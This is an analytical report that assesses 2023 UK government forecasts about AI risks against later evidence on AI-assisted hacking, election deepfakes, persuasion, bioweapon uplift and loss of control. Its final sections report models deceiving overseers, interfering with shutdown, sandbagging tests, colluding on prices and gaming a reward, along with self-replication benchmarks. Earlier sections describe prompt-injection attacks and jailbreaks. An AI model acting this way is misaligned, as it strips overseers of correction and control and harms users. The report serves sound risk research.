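Tests in controlled settings can show whether the attackers needed those people. AISI gives models cyber tasks graded by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By the autumn of 2025, they completed 50% on average. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience.

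On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models' 50% time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI treats eight months as an upper limit, so the true pace may have been faster. Anthropic cited a doubling time of six months from its own tests. The task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times. Better scaffolding can also raise scores. In one experiment, AISI increased a leading model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points just by rewriting its instructions and giving it better tools.

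A one-hour task is still much smaller than a break-in. If an attack takes ten such steps in a row, a model with an even chance at each step and only one try per step will complete the whole attack about once in a thousand attempts. Real attackers can often try again, which improves their odds, but each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice.

AISI built a practice network in which an attack had nine stages, and reported results for the first three, each tested separately. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two. This suggests that the human supervisors in the GTG-1002 campaign were useful, but the evidence is inconclusive because the attackers may have had a better scaffold than AISI and could choose easier targets.

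### The verdict on automated hacking

| What counts as "fully automate" | By the end of April 2025 | By the end of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes an attack on a simulated network | Yes, with purpose-built software | Yes |
| AI does most of the technical work in a real attack | No public evidence | Yes, if Anthropic's account is right |
| AI completes a real attack on a chosen target with no human approval | No public evidence | No public evidence |
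| AI replaces skilled hackers, even against strong defences | No | No |

The choice of cut-off affects only the second row. A reader who believes Anthropic and counts 80–90% automation as full automation would judge the forecast right with an April cut-off and wrong with a December one, and its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.49.

That is a strained reading of "fully", because people decided to go ahead with each of GTG-1002's attacks and had to check Claude's claims. Laboratory results should not settle the question either, because the paper was assessing threats to the public. The forecast was therefore right at both cut-offs, with a score of 0.09.

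The score makes the outcome look more clear-cut than it was. Nobody outside the group knows whether its operators approved each stage because they had to or because they were being careful. Spies have good reason to be careful, since a clumsy break-in can expose the whole operation. A criminal who didn't mind failing against most victims might have skipped the approvals and still made some money. The drafters' 30% reasonably allowed for that possibility.

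Later evidence suggests the forecast would not have held much longer. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

### The NCSC's two assessments

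The NCSC returned to the subject in January 2024 and May 2025, using the same probability yardstick. In the first assessment, it estimated how much AI would improve different attackers' abilities ("uplift") over the next two years, on a scale that rises from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

| Stage of an attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, organised crime, companies that sell hacking to states | Novices |
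|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The table is more informative than the security assessment, which usually treats criminals as one group. Its forecasts were good on deception, where AI's help is easiest to document. If Anthropic's account is accurate, however, they were too low on what AI could do inside a network. Claude tested stolen passwords across the victims' systems and worked out which systems each one opened, which is much more than "minimal" help. The campaign took place within the two-year forecast period.

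The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that advanced uses would stay with attackers who had expertise, money and good data for training their own AI. GTG-1002 seems to have had the expertise and money, but it used a commercial model that anyone could subscribe to, and it needed no special training data. The NCSC had, however, called it a "realistic possibility" that such requirements would matter less as better models spread. It had also stated that it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI.

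In its second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC put much more weight on commercial and open models, which it expected most groups other than the leading states to use or adapt. It thought the most important development would be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws, an area where it had foreseen only limited gains 16 months earlier.

In 2025 the NCSC forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to 2027. This forecast has the same 30% probability as the 2023 security assessment's and a deadline two years later, but it covers a narrower event. A fully automated attack on a badly protected small business would arguably have proved the 2023 forecast wrong, but it would not count against the 2025 one, which covers only advanced attacks. The narrower wording is better because it leaves less room for dispute, although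 "advanced" is still undefined.

The next sentence of the assessment, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", expresses no uncertainty. But a 30% chance of full automation implies a 30% chance that they won't need to. GTG-1002 appeared four months later and still had people in the loop, which is consistent with both sentences.

### Whether defence lagged behind attack

DSIT's discussion paper left open whether frontier AI would favour attackers or defenders in the long run. It said defence "may lag behind offence in the short term", because finding and repairing flaws automatically might need much more capable models than existed in 2023. The word "may" doesn't specify a probability, but the reason given for the forecast can be checked.

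Models became good enough sooner than that implied. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated defence systems. The finalists' systems searched widely used open-source software, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $150 on average.

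Defence still lagged because a repair protects only the organisations that install it, a reason DSIT did not give. The NCSC said in May 2025 that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Hospitals, councils and factories often take weeks or months to update their systems, and some industrial equipment is very hard to update. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expected a "digital divide" between systems that kept up and a large number that did not.

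AI products also gave defenders more to protect. The security assessment had warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In May 2025, the NCSC concluded that attackers could already use such techniques to get from an AI system into the wider systems around it. In June, researchers disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's private data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers harmed by it.

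Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the GTG-1002 campaign. It banned the accounts and warned the victims during the ten days it took to work out the extent of the operation, but some of the break-ins had succeeded by then. Anthropic could see the attack only because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company could have noticed, and the victims would have had to detect the intruders themselves.

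## Political manipulation and physical attacks to 2025

The security assessment divided the risks of generative AI into digital, political and physical ones, and ranked digital risks highest to 2025. It forecast that political risks would grow until they were "as significant as digital risks", and that physical risks would "likely" rise as companies built AI into more physical systems, including critical infrastructure.

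The first two claims are not quite consistent, because digital risks would no longer have been the highest if political risks had matched them by 2025. The claims probably mean that digital risks would do the most harm over the whole period and that political risks would catch up by the end. Only the forecast about physical risks uses a term from the yardstick.

A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had already used the same three categories, and Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) used them again that December in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*. They had interviewed more than 50 experts and, like the drafters, thought AI would mostly amplify old problems such as disinformation.

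The evidence on political risks is easier to follow if capability, use and effect are kept separate, because a persuasive model may never be used in a campaign, and a campaign may use one without changing any votes.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

Use is the easiest of the three to count. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, followed the 2024 elections. Its director, Alexander Babuta, had helped review the discussion paper. TechInformed reported that in May 2024 CETaS found signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023.

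CETaS then monitored the British general election that July and confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Europarabct reported that the count for the European Parliament and French elections combined was 11. CETaS found far more in the American presidential campaign but described the volume as "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

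CETaS found no conclusive evidence that any of this affected an election result. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell gave a British parliamentary committee two main reasons: there was little AI disinformation compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, also judged AI disinformation rarer and less effective than people had expected. They described how investigators quickly exposed an automated call to American voters that faked Joe Biden's voice, and deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's main elections, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

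The National Endowment for Democracy's *Manufacturing Deceit* seems to contradict CETaS, saying that experts have identified generative AI around nearly every national election since at least mid-2023. The two differ mostly in what they count, since CETaS was counting interference and much of the AI use was harmless. In Pakistan, Indonesia and India, for example, campaigns used AI to make messages from their own candidates. Arvind Narayanan, another of the discussion paper's reviewers, studied 78 cases of AI use in elections with his colleague Sayash Kapoor and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They thought that campaigners could have made most of the deceptive content without AI at modest cost.

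Professional propagandists seem to have reached the same view. Microsoft reported in August 2024 that nearly all the groups it tracked had tried AI content, but that many had since gone back to simple edits and false captions because they knew those worked (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2024).

A count of viral cases misses material that spreads in private groups, and the Brennan Center notes that WhatsApp and Telegram are hard for outsiders to monitor. It also misses campaigns made up of many small posts, none of which has to go viral. In Ghana's 2024 election, according to the University at Buffalo, investigators uncovered 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to promote one party and attack the opposition leader.

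The most serious case of alleged manipulation in 2024 was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The case had little to do with generative AI, as the published evidence was mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers.

The fakes became more ambitious in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to keep voters at home, financial scams built around elections, and disinformation that was harder to debunk. According to AI CERTs, a training company, a fabricated news broadcast in October announced that Ireland's presidential election had been cancelled and showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing. She won two days later with 63% of the vote, so the fake can't have decided the result,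 but it might have mattered in a close race.

### Experiments on persuasion

*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* stated that generative AI tools had "already been shown capable" of persuading people on political issues. The discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one view. When surveyed later, the participants agreed with that view considerably more often.

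Researchers have since run much larger experiments. AISI and several universities ran the largest, which was published in *Science* in December 2025. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 twice, and between the ratings most of them talked to a model that argued for one side. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group.

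Chatting with a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a short message the model had written. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than size, and let small open-weight models match much larger ones. The most persuasive setup shifted people's views by nearly 16 points on average.

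The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, nearly a third of the claims were wrong.

The UK government had put more weight on "hyper-targeted" content, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. In the *Science* study, tailoring arguments to individuals added less than one point. An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was small and not statistically significant. The *Science* study deserves more weight because it was larger, and Salvi and colleagues' estimate was compatible with anything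 from a 26% to a 160% increase.

Views about candidates are harder to change than views about issues. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that supported one of the candidates in a real election. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The researchers estimated that the larger effect was about four times that of typical television advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about ten points.

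These numbers don't translate directly into votes. The participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, while a real campaign has to get people to do so. Nobody argued for the other side. The effects also faded. In the *Science* study, about 40% remained after a month, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

The papers dealt mainly with propagandists pushing AI messages at voters, but many voters went to chatbots themselves. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of everyone eligible to vote, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. That audience was probably much larger than most political deepfakes had.

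This ordinary use of chatbots did no measurable harm in two randomised trials run by AISI. Participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost exactly the same extent. AISI noted that other studies had found otherwise. The result also depends on the chatbot's owner not trying to persuade anyone, and the *Science* study suggests how much could change if an owner did. Such use has continued to grow. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people were using chatbots both to find election information and to create it.

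### Slow damage to trust

Researchers who look for a changed election result will miss damage that builds up over years. Voters who can't tell real recordings from fake ones may stop believing either, and candidates who face abuse may stop standing. The 2023 warning about synthetic media "eroding democratic engagement and public trust" was closer to this gradual damage than to a changed result.

CETaS found no changed election results but takes the possibility of longer-term damage seriously. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) lists online harassment and uncertainty about which sources to trust among the early signs of such damage. Stockwell told the committee about deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them. He thought more cases might discourage women from standing for office. He also described a candidate whose profile picture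 looked AI-edited. People accused the candidate of not existing and abused him online.

The expectation of a deepfake was enough to cause that last incident. In an article by Stockwell (2025) for a security magazine, Babuta argued that fear of interference could damage democracy as much as the malicious content itself. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of the evidence from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. If Babuta is right, official warnings such as those of 2023 may have added slightly to the problem.

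Surveys measure public trust, but changes in it are hard to attribute to AI. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of dozens of countries found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time in 2023, and the figure was the same in 2024 and 2025. Trust in British governments fell to a record low in the 2024 British Social Attitudes survey, with only 12% of people trusting them to put the country before their party most of the time. But this trust had been falling for years before anyone could make a convincing deepfake, and voters had plenty of other reasons to lose it.

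The argument that trust erodes slowly is plausible, and two years of data can't refute it. But without a date or size for the decline, it can't be used to defend a forecast about 2025. Anyone who believes it should be able to say how far trust will fall, by when, and how the decline will differ between people who see many fakes and people who see few.

### How much online content AI makes

The paper gave no source for its warning that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. The date may have come from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which published a claim in 2022 that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026.

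The search-marketing company Graphite estimated the share of online articles written by AI. It ran an AI-writing detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive, published between January 2020 and May 2025. AI-written articles became as common as human-written ones around November 2024, and their share then stayed at about half. Another marketing company, Ahrefs, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. The two results differ so much partly because many pages mix human and AI writing, so the share depends on how much AI text a page must contain to count as AI-written. Detectors also make mistakes, and they become less accurate as models improve.

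People don't see or hear most of this material. Graphite found that about 86% of the articles in Google's search results were written by people. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that entirely AI-generated tracks made up 34% of the tracks it received each day but only about 0.5% of listening.

By the end of 2025, AI was producing a large share of new articles and songs, but not a large share of what people read and heard. There is no good estimate of its share of video and pictures, which matter more if "synthetic media" means deepfakes, as the paper's wording suggests. The warning was too vague to score but still useful, and AI's share of new articles reached a high level about a year before the date given in the warning.

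### Supply chains and lone attackers

On terrorism, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* said generative AI had "the potential" to help with propaganda, recruitment, weapons development and planning. It also forecast that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated attacks, a claim that can be scored. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, none of which a chatbot can supply.

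No sophisticated attack of this kind was publicly known by the end of 2025. The judgement was right at both cut-offs and scores 0.0006, but it was very easy to get right because such attacks were extremely rare even before chatbots existed. A year or two without one is therefore weak evidence about what prevented it. An impediment can also become much less effective without disappearing.

Some supply chains were poorly guarded. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of a dangerous influenza virus's DNA from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The UK government had warned in the discussion paper that AI posed the greatest risk where biological and chemical supply chains already had such weaknesses.

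Simpler attacks did involve chatbots. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, and shot himself. The police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

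It isn't clear that AI made either attack possible. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas attacker information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Neither attack was sophisticated in the paper's sense. But both men fit another of its judgements, that political activists and lone actors would "likely" use generative AI for ideological, political and personal purposes. That judgement scores 0.1225.

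### Chatbots against web search

The usual objection to fears about chatbots and weapons is that the same information is already online. In 2023 nobody could answer it properly. The discussion paper said it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this".

Several studies have since compared people using AI with people who had only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI both published results in January 2024, and Anthropic and AISI followed in 2025. All four tested written work, whereas Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

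| Comparison | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Small teams | Plan a biological attack on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer questions about biological threats | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Small groups | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63%, against 25% |
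| AISI | People without a scientific background | Write instructions for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a workable set |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Carry out the laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

On paper, the help from AI grew from almost nothing in early 2024 to a large advantage in 2025. The tasks and scoring differed, so the table doesn't measure the trend exactly, but the models had improved a great deal.

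### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, both with internet access. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had all AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

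Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the difference is not meaningful, and the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The work was much harder than any of them expected. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling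 of the odds of success.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew the cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group did it about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

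The participants' experience suggests why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly, and novices had no way to notice. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

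People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and the heaviest users were the most likely to succeed. AISI has not published enough detail to explain the difference.

The trial is the best evidence so far that advice that looks useful on paper helps much less in practice. Janjeva and colleagues had expected this in 2023, when they wrote of a "significant technical leap" between prompting a chatbot and making lethal materials. Of the two barriers the drafters named, the trial tested only "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people pick up by doing. It did not test supply chains, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and all the materials. The participants were students who worked four hours a day and were barred from studying at home, so a determined group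 with more time and some training might get further.

### Stricter safeguards in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions without waiting for laboratory evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and better security against theft of the model. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model could help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI described its decision as precautionary and also did not claim that its model could definitely provide such help.

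Hong and colleagues' results, which came out the following February, don't show that either company was wrong. Their range for a typical task went as high as a 2.6-fold increase, which would matter a great deal if the task were part of making a weapon.

The new protections made misuse harder without preventing it. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a public method took ten minutes to get the earlier model to answer dangerous biology questions. Getting answers from the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. Open-weight models were only months behind in capability and had no comparable protection.

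### Whether the ranking held

Digital risks did the most visible harm by the end of 2025, as the 2023 papers had forecast. AI-made images of child abuse, cloned voices in frauds and the GTG-1002 break-ins all had identifiable victims. The political cases were fewer and had no measurable effect on election results. The security company Recorded Future counted 82 deepfake cases involving public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, according to AI CERTs, and only about 13 of them involved electioneering.

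Political risks did not become "as significant as digital risks" in any way that researchers could measure. This forecast was the weakest part of the ranking, although it had no stated probability and has no score.

The forecast about physical risks is harder to judge, because a risk can rise without anything going wrong. The drafters were thinking of AI inside physical systems, and in August 2025 researchers gave a small demonstration by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's events, it switched off lights and turned on a boiler in the user's home. More products of this kind existed than in 2023, so the risk had almost certainly risen, from a low level. That gives the forecast a score of 0.1225. Generative AI had caused no publicly known serious damage to critical infrastructure.

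Ranking risks by past harm can seriously understate rare catastrophes. If there were a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a man-made pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, but incident counts would almost certainly include no such pandemic. The evidence therefore supports the papers' ranking for the harm that happened, but can't show whether physical risks should have been ranked last when the worst case is included.

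### Threats that nobody anticipated

The paper also forecast that threats would "almost certainly" emerge that had "not been anticipated". The best-known possible example is harm to people who become emotionally reliant on chatbots. In AISI's survey of 2,028 British people, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. When a popular companion service went down one day in June 2025, posts in its main online forum rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness and other symptoms of withdrawal.

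In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse.

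The security assessment doesn't mention any of this, but the discussion paper described a companion chatbot that quickly built intimacy with its users, one of whom was "happily retired from human relationships", and warned that models tend to agree with whatever the user believes. DSIT treated the intimacy as something an AI system might exploit to manipulate people, and missed the simpler danger that a vulnerable person might come to depend on the chatbot. So the government partly anticipated the harm if we judge it by everything it published that week, rather than by the security assessment alone.

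Emotional reliance on a chatbot also doesn't meet the assessment's definition of a threat, "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", because a lonely person can become dependent without anyone intending harm. The summary forecasts unanticipated threats, but the body of the assessment forecasts unanticipated risks, which is a broader category. Emotional reliance fits only the forecast in the body.

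Two malicious techniques fit the first better. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name. A 2025 study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues found that about a fifth of the recommended packages didn't exist.

The other technique is to fill the web with propaganda meant for chatbots instead of people. Stockwell lists these attacks among the new dangers of the 2025 elections. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network about a third of the time when asked about them. Academic researchers who used a wider range of questions later found a rate of about 5%, mostly on obscure subjects with few reliable sources. The 2023 papers listed "data poisoning" as a danger to AI systems but didn't connect it with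 propaganda.

With candidates like these, the forecast passes and scores 0.0006. It could hardly have failed, because nobody drew up a list of anticipated threats in 2023 against which to compare new ones. Almost any candidate could be described as either new or a version of something old, since false package names are a kind of malware and planted articles are a kind of disinformation. The sentence is sensible advice to officials to expect surprises, but testing it as a forecast would have required a published list, a minimum level of harm for a threat to count, and an independent judge.

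## Loss of control and existential risk

Loss of control, the last group of risks in the discussion paper, could arise without anyone intending it, unlike most of the harms discussed so far.

The UK government described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. They might hand important decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, or AI systems might act to increase their own influence at people's expense. The first would make the second easier, since a system that already runs something important would need less additional influence. The government gave neither outcome a date or a probability, so there is no forecast to score, but by the end of 2025 there was evidence on several steps of its argument.

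### Handing over decisions

The first route starts with commercial pressure, because organisations have more reason to let AI make decisions as it becomes cheaper and more capable. People also trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey cited by DSIT, 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. Once much of the economy depends on AI, reducing that dependence becomes expensive, and perhaps dangerous if nobody fully understands the systems involved. Society could then drift in a direction that no developer intended, and the drift might be hard to stop even if many people could see it happening, a problem that DSIT compared with climate change.

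DSIT thought the process had already begun, with recommendation algorithms that spread extremist content and medical software that misdiagnosed patients. These examples show organisations relying on flawed systems but not, as the argument also requires, finding it hard to stop. One of DSIT's medical sources was about IBM's Watson, and a large American cancer hospital had dropped its Watson project by 2017.

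By 2025 there were slightly better examples. AISI reported that autonomous AI systems were working in finance, and that some transferred cryptocurrency and other assets. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users objected that within days it brought the old model back for paying customers. OpenAI had not lost control, since it could have refused, but users' attachment to the old model had made it harder to withdraw, which is a mild case of what DSIT described.

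### Systems that seek influence

For the second route, an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person. Someone might instruct a system to preserve itself, and DSIT noted that some people regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. It could also come about by accident, in four steps:

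1. Developers cannot reliably give a system exactly the goals they intend.
2. An advanced system may therefore end up with an unintended goal.
3. Less human control would help with many possible goals, because a system can do more if nobody corrects it or switches it off.
4. A system that consistently acts to advance its goals may therefore reduce human control without instructions from anyone.

The first step has good support. In a 2017 experiment that DSIT cited, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The fourth step is much less certain. The language models of 2023 had no obvious single goal guiding everything they did, and developers might be able to train later systems to accept correction. DSIT reported that some researchers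 doubted anyone could assess such hypothetical scenarios, while others thought loss of control was the default result of the way AI was developing.

DSIT also cited Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but left out its probabilities. Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible to build advanced AI agents that can plan, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive at 40%. He then gave a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones would seek power in damaging ways, a 40% chance that this would grow until humanity lost its power, and a 95% chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

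0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. Doubling the third number, on the difficulty of building safe systems, doubles the total. In 2023 there was little evidence to settle what that number should be.

### Conditions for an existential threat

GO-Science defined an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or the collapse of society, and considered whether frontier AI could pose one. In its summary, the UK government said that to pose such a risk, AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems, and be able to avoid being switched off.

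The paper's summary made an existential threat sound harder to bring about than the body did. The body describes three possible pathways, and only one clearly requires all the conditions in the summary. In that one, a highly autonomous system pursues its goal in a way that harms people and resists correction. In another, one company gains such a lead that its model controls many key systems, or underlies the models that do, and they fail in unexpected ways. In the third, people come to depend irreversibly on systems they do not fully understand. They might still be able to switch the systems off, but doing so would cause too much damage.

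GO-Science's experts named five capabilities that could increase the risk: autonomy, evading shutdown or human oversight, cooperation with other AI systems, situational awareness, and self-improvement. They disagreed about whether these would appear only if developers designed them or could emerge unplanned in larger models. GO-Science said this matters for regulation because governments would find it harder to prohibit a capability that nobody had designed. It added that there were no universally agreed tests for any of the five.

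### The five capabilities by the end of 2025

Autonomy improved the most clearly, as the leading models' time horizons grew from a few minutes to several hours. Developers built agents deliberately, because customers wanted them. Agents were still unreliable when left unsupervised for long periods. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took orders, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and lost money.

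The second capability, evading shutdown or oversight, includes self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. AISI tests the skills this requires with RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 evaluations. It published trends for 11 of them, covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

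That is a large increase in little more than two years, but a model's chance of escaping was lower than 60%, because it would have to complete several stages in a row. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In practice the chance would have been lower still, because the models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the last two stages. AISI had also simplified the tasks, and a real attempt would have to avoid detection. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside a laboratory.

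These tests measure whether a model can do tasks such as copying files when a researcher assigns them, not whether it would do them unprompted. Laboratory experiments in 2024 and 2025 found that some models would deceive their overseers or interfere with a shutdown, mostly in artificial situations designed to provoke such behaviour. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

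There was less evidence on cooperation between AI systems, and much of it came from games and simulations. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents were instructed to make long-term profits, with no mention of collusion, and soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Other researchers found that GPT-4 did poorly in games where two players do best by taking turns to get the outcome each prefers. Cooperation worked better when developers organised it. In 2025 Anthropic had one Claude model divide research questions among several others, and this team scored 90% higher than a single model on the company's own test. The team also used far more computing power, which may account for some of the gain.

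The fourth capability, situational awareness, is a model's ability to work out its own circumstances. GO-Science was concerned that a model might act differently during tests and so hide harmful characteristics. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The models estimated how likely each one was to be a test. Given one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

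Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether such awareness changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. They measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

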